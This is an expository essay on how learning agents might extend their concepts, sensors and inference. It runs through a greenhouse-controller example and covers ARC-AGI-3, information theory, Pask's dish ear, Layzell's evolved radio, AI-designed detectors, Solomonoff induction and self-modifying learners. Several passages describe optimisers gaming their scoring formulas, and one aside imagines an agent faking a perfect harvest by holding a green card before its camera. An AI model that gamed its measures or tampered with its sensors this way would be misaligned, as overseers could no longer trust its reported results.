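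*EvoSCM* (2026) addresses what to do after a failed prediction. Its agent keeps an explicit causal model, so it can trace the failure to a particular belief and revise that belief. In tests involving invented physical laws, materials and gene networks, the agent explained and predicted more accurately than the agents it was compared with, and made better use of its experiments. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), a test environment for this kind of inquiry, separates two reasons for failing. It measures how much of the hidden mechanism an agent's evidence already supports, and how much of it the agent's notes explain using that evidence. A large gap between the two means the agent has the data but not the concepts needed to explain it.

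### Unfamiliar games and a fixed model

All these systems extend their vocabulary by some special procedure. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives an idea of how far a system can get in an unfamiliar environment without one. It consists of small visual games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do, how the game behaves and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that models such games by writing programs, reports that 25 games are public and that the organisers hold back two further sets of 55.

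The score rewards economy as well as success. Suppose a game has $L$ levels and the agent gets through the first $k$ of them. Let $h_l$ be the number of actions that people needed on level $l$ at their first attempt, $a_l$ the number that the agent needed, and $e_l$ the square of $h_l/a_l$, capped at 1.15. Later levels carry more weight, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\ \sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,e_l\right)$$

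An agent that completes three of five levels in as many actions as people took scores 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 10 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that the agent understood the game slowly rather than not at all.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every environment, and that the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. In July the foundation reported a score of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's new flagship model.

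The same September report also gives Astra 99.9 per cent. The two figures come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and manages its memory. The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the foundation treats it as the figure to compare with others. The higher figure comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test. The Next Web's September article was headlined *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

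The lower score is the right one for comparing models. But the 37-point gap is also interesting, because a harness changes what a model sees and remembers but not its weights. The same model got a good way into unfamiliar games with plain software around it, and nearly all the way with better software that OpenAI engineers wrote. If Astra had written that software for itself during play, it would have been a striking case of useful self-modification.

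Scores from other settings don't belong in the same series. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates the foundation's offline competition from the results that companies' models obtain on the public games. In the competition, a program has nine hours on a single graphics processor and no network connection. The companies' models have no such limits, and their results have no standard verification. The paper gives a score of 16.53 under the competition's rules. It also argues that performance on the test depends more on perception than on planning. If that is right, much of the difficulty is in representation, specifically in identifying objects in a grid of numbers.

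The foundation built the games from what it calls Core Knowledge, the basic notions of objects, number, space and purposeful movement that people have from early childhood. A high score is therefore evidence that a system can find unfamiliar rules among familiar kinds of things, or in Boden's terms, that it explores very well. Since people solve every game from the same grid, the display and the results of a player's own moves must provide the evidence it needs. The greenhouse controller's three instruments may not provide the evidence that it needs.

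## New sensors and the information that inference cannot supply

How much evidence a set of instruments provides is something one can calculate. The method comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 and which measures uncertainty in bits. If a cause $C$ has possible values $c$ with probabilities $p(c)$, the uncertainty about it, called its entropy, is

$$H(C) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

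Two equally likely causes give an entropy of one bit, and a cause that is certain gives zero. Learning a set of readings $R$ usually reduces the uncertainty. The average reduction is the *mutual information* between the cause and the readings,

$$I(C;R) = H(C) - H(C \mid R)$$

where $H(C \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has the readings.

### The data-processing inequality

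Let $Z$ be anything an agent works out from its readings, such as an average, a forecast or a diagnosis. If the cause can affect $Z$ only by way of the readings, then

$$I(C;Z) \le I(C;R)$$

This is the *data-processing inequality*. In words, no processing of sensor readings can carry more information about the world than the readings do. The proof is short. One can split the information that $R$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $C$ in two ways:

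$$I(C;R) + I(C;Z \mid R) = I(C;Z) + I(C;R \mid Z)$$

Someone who already has the readings learns nothing more about the cause from $Z$, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right is never negative, so $I(C;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(C;R)$.

The proof does not depend on the agent's language or on how clever its program is. It also holds if the program uses random numbers, because a coin toss inside the controller is independent of the state of the plants. The random sampling in Deigan's answer to Fodor can therefore give an agent a new hypothesis, but no evidence for it.

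Suppose the yellowing in the greenhouse has one of two equally likely causes, ethylene or root rot from waterlogged soil. Both get worse in cold weather, and both would leave the same record of temperature, humidity, green share and heater use. The readings then carry 0 bits of information about which cause is responsible, so a program that runs only on those readings can't determine the cause, even if it has acquired the concept of ethylene.

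Now add a gas sensor that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whichever cause is present. Its reading $S$ leaves some doubt, and the information it supplies is

$$I(C;S) = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A second reading whose errors are independent of the first's raises the total to about 0.74 bits. The amount of information also depends on how likely each cause was beforehand. If only one such greenhouse in ten has ethylene, one reading from the same sensor supplies 0.21 bits, and a positive reading is right only half the time.

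Cariani reached the same conclusion without the formula, but he also writes that adding another independent feature always increases the information available for classification. That claim is too strong, because a sensor that counted passing cars would be independent of the other three and still supply 0 bits about the yellowing.

### Unused information and informative actions

The inequality limits an agent to the information in its readings, which may be much more than the agent currently extracts. The controller's formula uses only the latest day's readings. If ethylene yellowed the leaves two days after a cold night, but rot took a week, the sixty-day log would contain information about the cause that a better program could extract. The exposure variable is a gain of this kind. It is hard to know when no such gains remain, because a search that finds no pattern in the log may have stopped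 too early.

A gardening manual would also help, since the agent might learn from it that leaky flues are much more common than root rot. But the manual is another input, which contains other people's observations, so reading it goes beyond processing the three sensors' output. What a language model has absorbed from text is also an input of this kind.

An agent can also act so that its old sensors become informative. The controller could let the gas out by leaving the vent open on cold nights for a fortnight. Suppose the crop then recovers nine times in ten if the cause was ethylene, and one time in ten if it was rot. The camera's report, which carried no information about the cause before, now carries 0.53 bits, as much as the gas sensor. This doesn't violate the inequality, because opening the vent produced readings that were not in the log.

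However, an open vent also dries the house, which might relieve root rot. The camera would then show a recovery in both cases, and the test would not distinguish between them. The controller should therefore run the misting line during the test to keep the moisture constant.

### Why intervention can answer what observation cannot

Such precautions are needed because seeing that two things go together does not show what happens when one of them changes. The controller's mistake about humidity is an example. Suppose that half of all nights are cold, and that the heater burns only on those nights. The air is damp on 80 per cent of cold nights and 20 per cent of warm ones, but the dampness does no harm. New yellowing follows 60 per cent of cold nights, because of the ethylene, and 10 per cent of warm nights, for other reasons.

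In the controller's log, yellowing follows 50 per cent of damp nights but only 20 per cent of dry ones, so dampness looks harmful. The controller could instead toss a coin each evening to decide whether to make the air damp with the misting line. Yellowing would then follow 35 per cent of the misted nights and 35 per cent of the others. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

$$P(\text{yellowing} \mid \text{damp}) = 0.50, \qquad P(\text{yellowing} \mid do(\text{damp})) = 0.35$$

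where $do$ marks a condition that someone has brought about. The coin toss works because it has no connection with the weather, the heater or anything else that might affect the leaves, including things that the controller has never recorded.

An agent can sometimes answer the causal question from a log, without an experiment. If the controller compares only the cold nights, it finds that leaves yellowed after 60 per cent of the damp ones and 60 per cent of the dry ones. But this method works only if no unrecorded factor affects both dampness and leaves, and the controller cannot rule out such a factor from the log.

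In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that the ability to act only makes a machine more efficient at learning cause and effect, because a program without a body could infer the same things from a large enough dataset of relevant observations. This is true if the dataset includes experiments done by others, or if the program can rely on sound assumptions about what causes what. Without either, two causal models may predict exactly the same passive observations, in which case more observations of that kind will never distinguish between them.

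The agent's effectors limit what it can find out by intervening. The vent lets out carbon monoxide and other flue gases along with the ethylene, so the controller could not learn which gas harms the crop, however it scheduled the venting. It could learn that burning with the vent shut brings in something harmful and that opening the vent removes it. That would be enough to save the crop, and it is the kind of knowledge that Drescher's program stored in its synthetic items.

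### Four ways to extend sensing

Opening the vent to see what happens is active measurement, Cariani's term for one of four strategies in his 1998 paper by which a device could extend its own sensing.

The simplest is prosthesis, in which the device puts an object between an existing sensor and the world. A Geiger counter is a prosthesis for the ear. The listener's ear stays the same, but the clicks now indicate radiation, which no ear can detect. For the greenhouse, imagine a card printed with a green dye that fades in ethylene. With the card in front of the camera, the green share would depend on the gas. Cariani points out that a prosthesis uses up some of the old sense to provide the new one, and here the card would hide part of the crop. (An agent that can put things in front of its camera could also hold up a plain green card and record a perfect harvest.)

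Active measurement uses movement instead of new hardware. A child pokes an object to see whether it moves, and Cariani regards most experimental science as an elaborate form of poking. But a movement used for measurement isn't available for anything else. While the controller keeps the vent open for its test, it can't use the vent to regulate the temperature.

A device can also build an entirely new sensor. Cariani's biological example is the immune system, which constantly produces antibodies of many shapes, makes more of those that bind to an invader, and refines them through small mutations. This lets the body acquire a detector for a germ that none of its ancestors encountered.

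Cariani's last strategy is internal sensing, in which the device carries a detailed internal copy of its surroundings and forms new detectors that respond to the copy. In the inner ear, for instance, hair cells respond to a fluid whose movements follow the vibrations of the air. The greenhouse camera forms a whole picture before its software reduces it to one number. A controller with access to the picture could form a detector for curled leaves, or for yellowing that starts at the bottom of the plant. By the data-processing inequality, the picture carries at least as much information about the cause as the green share does. But a detector that works on the picture can't provide more information than the picture contains. Cariani accepts this limit, writing that the method depends on how much of the world's richness the internal medium captures.

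Internal sensing uses information that has already reached the device, while prosthesis, active measurement and new sensors change what reaches it. A program can do internal sensing by itself, but the other methods require something physical to move or grow.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

In the 1950s the British cybernetician Gordon Pask grew a sensor in a dish. Bird and Di Paolo describe how this came about in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*. Pask and his friend Stafford Beer, who did operations research for a steel company, wanted a machine that could adapt to disturbances its designer had not imagined. They thought the choice of material mattered, and Beer ruled out electronics because somebody would have to specify every part. He tried using electromagnets to influence a tank of water fleas that had swallowed iron filings, but loose iron built up in the water and disrupted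 the colony.

Pask's material was an acidic solution of ferrous sulphate with small platinum electrodes in it. When current flows between the electrodes, iron comes out of the solution and forms thin threads where the current is strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it draws more current and grows. A thread that carries no current dissolves back into the solution. The power supply limits the total current, so when one thread draws more, less is left for the others. Most side branches disappear, some threads fork, and unstable neighbouring threads sometimes merge.

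This gives the dish a simple memory. If the experimenter changes the pattern of current, a new network slowly replaces the old one. If he then restores the original pattern, something like the old network grows back. The longer a network has been stable, the more slowly it breaks down and the faster it returns.

Pask trained the dish by connecting some electrodes to an output device and increasing the current supply whenever the output did what he wanted. The extra current was the only reward, and it allowed more growth without specifying where.

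Beer remembered a night in 1956 or 1957 when he and Pask cut pieces out of the threads and watched them grow back. They wanted a harder test, and Pask suggested that the dish should learn to respond to sound, since sound waves could in principle affect a liquid. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic, and Pask, watching the dish, announced that it was growing an ear. In later experiments he grew a network that responded to a tone of 50 Hz (cycles per second). With further training, it could tell that tone from one of 100 Hz. Bird and colleagues give the time as about half a day. Pask also grew one system that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity.

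The evidence is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Beer published his memories of the night more than forty years later and could not recall exactly how they had rewarded the dish. The microphone already detected sound, and his account, as Bird and Di Paolo quote it, doesn't explain how its signal reached the threads. The later experiments used tones of 50 Hz, the frequency of British mains electricity, and 100 Hz, twice that frequency, so anyone repeating the work would want to make sure that the threads were responding to vibration and not to electrical interference. The result is still plausible, since Pask reported it in 1959 and the mechanism he described could produce it.

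### The evolved radio

The second device came about by accident. Paul Layzell had built an "evolvable motherboard", a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that components plug into. A computer sets the switches in less than a thousandth of a second, and each setting connects the components into a different circuit. Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillates at 25,000 Hz. Engineers normally set the timing of an oscillator with a capacitor and a resistor, but he gave the board only ten transistors and used a genetic algorithm to find the connections. The algorithm tests a population of circuits, keeps the better ones, and makes new ones by mixing and mutating their switch settings.

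Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the fitness function, the formula that scored each circuit. Let $a$ be the average strength of the output and $f$ its average frequency over 20 samples, which together took two thousandths of a second. Let $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies, $f_t$ the target, and $k$ a constant. For any frequency above 60 Hz,

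$$\text{fitness} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_t - |f_t - f|\bigr)$$

and below that the fitness is just $a$. A steady signal at 20,000 Hz earns 80 per cent of the largest possible frequency bonus. If its frequency wobbles so much that the lowest sample is half the highest, it earns 40 per cent. The term $a$ rewards a strong output of any kind, even noise. Layzell added it because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone had given the search nothing to start from.

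In 10 of 20 runs, the search produced a true oscillator, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators to reach their target frequencies through evolution in real hardware. Nobody could fully explain how they worked. Swapping a transistor for a nominally identical one changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent, and the circuits did not oscillate when simulated on a computer.

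Other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed weak outputs, between 10 and 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequencies. These circuits had apparently amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which were steady enough for two thousandths of a second to earn a good score. The formula rewarded a strong, steady signal near the target but did not require the circuit to generate it.

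A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws hardly any current. As first printed, the article by Bird and colleagues stated that the experimenters had arranged these to create the radio. The journal later published an erratum, attributing the error to late editorial changes and clarifying that the circuits themselves had arranged them. The circuits used the copper tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial and connected them to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The correction matters because if the engineers had supplied the aerial, the machine would not have made its own sensor.

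The search also produced circuits that depended on other equipment in the room. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had depended on the oscilloscope Layzell was using to measure them, because it gave them a path to earth. Circuits that rely on such accidents often fail elsewhere. Bird and Layzell see this as a drawback that comes with the method, because an engineer who rules out such dependence gets more reliable circuits but also prevents the search from finding new sensors.

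They also argue that simulating the evolution of a new sensor is practically impossible, because the programmer must decide in advance which features of the environment affect which components. The simulated laboratory would contain radio waves from the computers only if somebody had thought to include them. The argument seems right about the kind of simulation they have in mind, but it concerns the channels between a device and its surroundings, not the search method.

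### Whether these devices left their designers' domain

Bird and Layzell name three properties that the ear and the radio share: both were tested in the physical world, and their components had no fixed function and were sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. This sensitivity was there from the start. Vibration already reached Pask's dish, and radio waves already reached Layzell's board. Training arranged the material so that these influences changed a measured output. If the finished ear could tell two equally likely tones apart without error, its output carried one bit of information about the tone. That is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the vibrations in the dish carried at least as much.

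Beaulieu and Kriegman generalize that a component can become a sensor for something only if that thing can affect the component's physical state and the component's upkeep depends on the sensitivity being useful. They also point out that when an algorithm can change some of its own constraints, its designers have decided which ones. The designers of the ear and the radio therefore set the range of possible sensors without listing them. Pask did not need to know what shape of thread would respond to 50 Hz, whereas an engineer who fits a microphone has to know how sound moves a membrane.

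Most machines cannot do what Pask's dish did, because good engineering prevents it. Pask remarked, in a passage Beaulieu and Kriegman quote, that an electronic valve which responds to heat or vibration is a bad valve. A digital chip gives the same results in a warm room as in a cool one because its designers worked to ensure that. For the same reason, Beaulieu and Kriegman say, an image classifier will not develop a sense of temperature, even if one would help it classify images.

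People also set the goals. Pask chose sound, magnetism and acidity, and rewarded the responses he wanted. His rewards carried information, because he knew which tone was playing and could signal when the dish had responded correctly. The greenhouse controller has no trainer who can detect ethylene. It would have to judge a new sensor by whether the crop did better, which takes weeks. In Layzell's experiment, a formula replaced the trainer, and the radio scored well on the formula without doing what he wanted.

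The ear and the radio went beyond "the domain its creators specified" in one of the phrase's three meanings, because they registered physical differences for which nobody had given them a sensor. Pask's dish did so while performing tasks he chose, and the radio circuits while failing at theirs. Neither device had much of a world model to extend. Nothing in the radio represented the computers that produced the signal, so if someone had switched them off, the output would have changed but the circuit could not have inferred the cause. Drescher's program represented hidden conditions but could not sense anything new. A controller would need both abilities to understand ethylene, and neither experiment tests whether one machine can combine them.

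### Instruments that programs have designed

Since then, the most impressive work on machine-made sensing has been done in simulation. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light along two arms, each four kilometres long, and comparing the beams when they return. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal publication 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program to search for better detector layouts.

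They gave the program a template, a grid of beam splitters and mirrors with lasers on three sides and a light detector on the fourth. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as distances, laser powers and the share of light that each mirror lets through. The program can also change the layout by adjusting these numbers, because a mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect. Finesse, the standard simulator in the field, calculated how faint a wave each design could detect. The researchers also set limits based on near-future hardware, including a maximum length of four kilometres and the maximum light levels that the optics can withstand.

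Krenn and colleagues chose the objective too. In the version that Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, use for their own designs, the program minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log S(f_i) + \text{penalties}$$

where $S(f_i)$ is the smallest distortion that the design can detect at frequency $f_i$, and the penalties apply when light levels exceed what the hardware can stand. Krenn and colleagues ran separate searches for the frequencies they expect from different sources, among them supernovae and colliding neutron stars.

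The program used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. The comparison was fair because the researchers first tuned Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. At the frequencies where they did best, the leading designs were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. Because the volume of space a detector can observe grows with the cube of its range, this design might observe nearly 69 times as many events.

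These figures come from the simulator and leave out some kinds of noise. Krenn and colleagues calculated the thermal noise of their simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors. They had to repeat the optimisation with a minimum cavity length of five metres. The optimisation also had a loophole like the one in Layzell's experiment. When the program evaluated a design at too few frequencies, it produced detectors that were extremely sensitive only at those frequencies. They closed the loophole by checking 100 frequencies.

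Several of the layouts surprised the experts. Many of them feed laser light into the arms from the side, whereas LIGO sends one beam through a central splitter. One all-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser. Another amplifies the signal with very light mirrors that move under the pressure of the light, which the researchers consider a new generalisation of a known effect. The program supplied lists of settings, and physicists had to simplify them and identify the principles behind the designs.

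Later work has made the search faster without changing what people supply. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Finesse, used it to search for designs, checked the results with Finesse, and retrained the network on the checked designs. For a three-by-three grid, this cut the time needed to reach a set sensitivity from 32 hours to about three and a half. The network began with a million random designs, fewer than 5 per cent of them feasible, but soon proposed designs far better than any it had seen. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026) applies machine learning to a simulated network of fictional detectors. The program chooses the length and orientation of detectors at two given locations, then tunes their internal settings.

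In all of this work, people decided what to detect and supplied the laws that connect it to the instrument. Krenn and colleagues state explicitly that the approach requires a very large space of designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. The greenhouse controller lacks such a simulator because its model doesn't include ethylene. Designing an instrument is also a form of inference, so the data-processing inequality applies to it. Even a perfect blueprint for an ethylene detector carries no information about whether there is ethylene in the greenhouse, and someone has to build the detector and switch it on to get that information.

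### Finding a sensor for an unknown cause

An agent that doesn't know what it is missing can't specify the right sensor, but it could try out many. *Metasensor* proposes a layer of extra hardware and software between a robot and its surroundings. The hardware is a variety of sensors, preferably ones that respond to a wide range of signals, such as a detector of electric fields from 10 million to 26.5 billion Hz. The software searches for a way of interpreting their output that helps the robot with its task, and passes the result to the robot's existing inputs. A robot with only light sensors would receive it as flashes of light, which makes the layer a prosthesis in Cariani's sense. Nobody had built one when the proposal appeared, but an earlier experiment that it cites is somewhat encouraging. Simulated robots did better when evolution could change both their sensors and their control program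 than when it could change only one, and they used fewer sensors than were available.

The greenhouse controller could do something similar with twenty assorted sensors on its spare inputs. All twenty can record through the same winter, so it would not have to try them one at a time, as it does with changes to its program. In the spring it could look for sensors whose readings had risen before the leaves turned yellow. If one sensor responds to ethylene and each of the other nineteen has a 5 per cent chance of appearing relevant by coincidence, the search should produce about one false lead besides the true one. The controller could tell them apart by opening the vent on randomly chosen cold nights and checking which reading falls when the leaves recover. If none of the twenty responds to ethylene or to anything that accompanies it, any apparent leads will be coincidences, and the records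 won't show whether the controller should ask for different sensors or consider causes other than a gas.

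## How far data and computation let an agent redesign its inference

Even when a sensor's readings contain information about the cause of the damage, the controller has to extract it, and a better method of inference extracts more. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that never needs a new concept, because it starts with every hypothesis a computer could express.

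### A learner that starts with every computable hypothesis

Suppose we write the greenhouse's history as a string of bits, with 1 for each night that new yellowing follows and 0 for every other night. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next bit by weighing every program that could have printed the string so far. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the weights with a universal machine $U$, which is a computer that can run any program. If we feed $U$ coin tosses as its program, the probability that its output begins with the string $s$ is

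$$M(s) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers the programs $p$ that print something beginning with $s$ and have no superfluous bits at the end, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. A program of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. The learner's probability for a 1 after $s$ is $M(s1)$ divided by $M(s0) + M(s1)$.

Suppose first that the yellowing follows an exact rule, and that the shortest program for it has $K$ bits. This length is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the sequence. The program alone adds $2^{-K}$ to $M(s)$, however long the string becomes. Whenever the learner favours the wrong bit, the bit that actually comes had at most half the weight, so $M(s)$ at least halves. It can't fall below $2^{-K}$, so the learner makes at most $K$ wrong guesses in its whole life. If the rule about burning with the vent shut takes 60 bits, the learner guesses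 wrong on at most 60 nights. (It may consult the temperature and heater readings as it goes, which does not affect the argument.)

Real yellowing is partly a matter of chance, so the truth is a probability distribution $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability of yellowing on night $t$, given the record so far, and $\xi_t$ the learner's forecast. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that

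$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] < \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the histories that $\mu$ could produce. The proof resembles the halving argument. The learner gives any history at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability, apart from a constant factor, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two never exceeds about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. On average, each night adds at least twice the squared difference between the forecasts to this logarithm, so the squares add up to at most half of $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

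For a true environment of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. A forecast that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the learner can make at most 1,386 forecasts that bad, and fewer than 35,000 that are off by 0.1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit twice as large only because it adds up the errors for both possible bits. Neither limit shows when the bad forecasts will occur.

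These bounds apply to forecasts, not explanations. If two programs predict the same readings, their relative weight never changes. If ethylene and root rot would leave the same record, the learner keeps the odds its prior gave them, as the data-processing inequality requires.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Calculating $M(s)$ requires determining which programs ever print $s$, and no program can do this in every case, because some programs run for a very long time before printing anything. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the forecasts are still computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge on the right forecast, but nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is. Approximation also takes a lot of computation. There are $2^{60}$ possible programs of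 60 bits, and a computer that tried a million per second would need about 36,500 years to try them all.

### How the starting language biases the learner

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule depends on the machine $U$, in effect the programming language. If a translator from one language into another takes 200 bits, a rule of 60 bits in the first takes at most 260 in the second. The translator's length is fixed, so changing the language changes the limit on the number of errors only by a constant. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) repeats the usual caution that a poor enough choice of machine can make this limit arbitrarily large, though still finite.

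The choice of universal machine can matter a great deal to an agent with a limited life. Someone could design a universal machine that uses the first 4,000 bits of every program to scramble the first 4,000 bits of output. A learner based on this machine that predicted one bit each night would give 50-50 odds for eleven years before it started to learn.

A bad prior is a greater risk for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, can recover from a bad prior because its errors provide evidence. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI extends Solomonoff's prior to all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. It learns only about the consequences of actions it takes, and a bad prior may lead it to avoid the informative ones.

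Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how bad this can get with what they call a dogmatic prior. Pick any computable routine, such as never opening the vent on a cold night. Now imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The prior gives this environment a weight of $1/2$, and gives the ordinary mixture of all environments a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a departure from the routine is worth at most

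$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

because only the ordinary mixture offers any reward afterwards. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Both environments predict the same readings while the routine continues, so no reading ever counts against the threat. A controller with this prior would never run the venting test that could identify the cause of the yellowing, even though its hypotheses include the correct one.

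Requiring that the machine behind a prior translate easily to and from ordinary machines may not exclude such priors. On the machine that yields the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a program for an ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits. The translation in the other direction has to include the routine, which may also be short. Leike and Hutter add that any such requirement needs a reference machine, so it only replaces one choice of machine with another. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking for a stable ranking of machines according to how easily they simulate one another, and found that no such ranking exists.

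Extra exploration removes the dependence on the prior in one sense. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore described in 2013, performs as well as possible on average in the long run, whichever machine defines its prior. To do so, it must take actions it already considers very likely to be damaging or dangerous. In the greenhouse, that could mean turning off the heater in a hard frost to see what happens. The standard also has a loophole, because an agent stuck in a trap where nothing it does matters counts as performing as well as possible.

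AIXI is even further from practice than Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no series of computed estimates converges on AIXI's behaviour in general, though one can converge on the behaviour of a version that only has to achieve nearly the highest reward.

### Learners that enlarge their own hypothesis class

Practical learners start with a small hypothesis class, and a self-modifying one can exchange it for a larger class as it goes along. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin work out when such an agent can still learn from a limited amount of data. They distinguish five kinds of change:

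| Kind of change | Example in the greenhouse controller | Effect on the predictors it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A different method of fitting the weights | None, if the formula stays the same |
| Representational | A term for exposure in the formula | Adds predictors directly |
| Architectural | One formula for cold nights and another for warm ones | Adds predictors if the new layout can express more |
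| Substrate | A processor with a different amount of memory | None between equivalent computers, but a severe loss of memory can make learning impossible |
| Metacognitive | A new rule for choosing and approving edits | Mainly filters which edits, and so which predictors, the controller reaches |

They ask whether the agent's reachable family remains *distribution-free learnable*. A class of predictors has this property if, for any chosen accuracy and confidence, a fixed number of examples is enough to find a predictor nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever process produces the examples. "Fixed" means that the designer can state the number without knowing anything about the greenhouse.

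Whether such a number exists depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. One example is the class of rules that label a night harmful if the heater burned for more than a certain number of hours. Changing the limit can give any single night either label. But if the heater burned longer on one night than on another, no limit labels the first night harmless and the second harmful, so the class has VC dimension 1.

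Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the reachable family is distribution-free learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Limiting the VC dimension of each class the agent passes through is not enough. A class with a single predictor has VC dimension 0, but an agent that could move through all such classes could reach every predictor.

For the "if" half, the proof uses a standard result. Let $D$ be a limit on the VC dimension, $n$ the number of examples, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured error of every predictor in the family differs from its true error by at most

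$$g = c\,\sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The limit holds for all predictors in the family at once, so it holds for whichever one the agent ends up with, by whatever route. The predictor with the lowest measured error is therefore within $2g$ of the best, and a large enough $n$ makes $2g$ as small as one likes.

For the "only if" half, suppose that the VC dimension is infinite, and take any number $n$ of examples. The family can label some set of $2n$ points in every possible way. Suppose the examples come from these points with equal probability, and a coin toss decides each point's label. The agent sees at most $n$ of the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so on average it errs on at least a quarter of new cases. Yet the family contains a predictor that labels all $2n$ points correctly. Therefore no fixed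 number of examples is sufficient.

To show how an agent might cross this boundary, Wang, Dorchen and Jin use a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $k$ can change sign at most $k$ times, and the class of such polynomials has VC dimension $k+1$. The learner raises the degree by one whenever this increases its utility, its own measure of how well it is doing. It can also change its fitting method, but that only affects how it searches among polynomials of the current degree.

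In the greenhouse, the number could stand for the hours of burning, and the right answer might be a simple limit, which needs only degree 1. If the camera mislabels a few of the sixty nights in the log, higher-degree polynomials fit those mistakes too. A polynomial of degree 59 can fit any labels on sixty nights with different hours of burning, so a perfect score on the log would not be evidence that it could forecast the sixty-first night.

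On a fixed log, though, growth stops on its own if the utility depends only on fit, because no edit can improve a perfect score. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that growth continues without end only for a utility that also rewards capacity itself, in an agent that can always find an edit that adds capacity without harming the fit. Few designers would deliberately include such a reward. But an agent whose log keeps growing could still add a degree for every new mistake, and its capacity would then have no permanent limit. The boundary is as secure as the classical theory it comes from, but the proof does not address how often real agents would cross it, which is an empirical question.

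### A rule for accepting changes

Wang, Dorchen and Jin also propose a rule for keeping an agent's self-modifications safe. The agent or its designer fixes a family of predictors with VC dimension at most $D$ before looking at the test data. The agent then adopts a change only if the new class lies within this family and the new predictor's error on $n$ separate test examples is lower than the old one's by at least $2g + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a margin the designer chooses.

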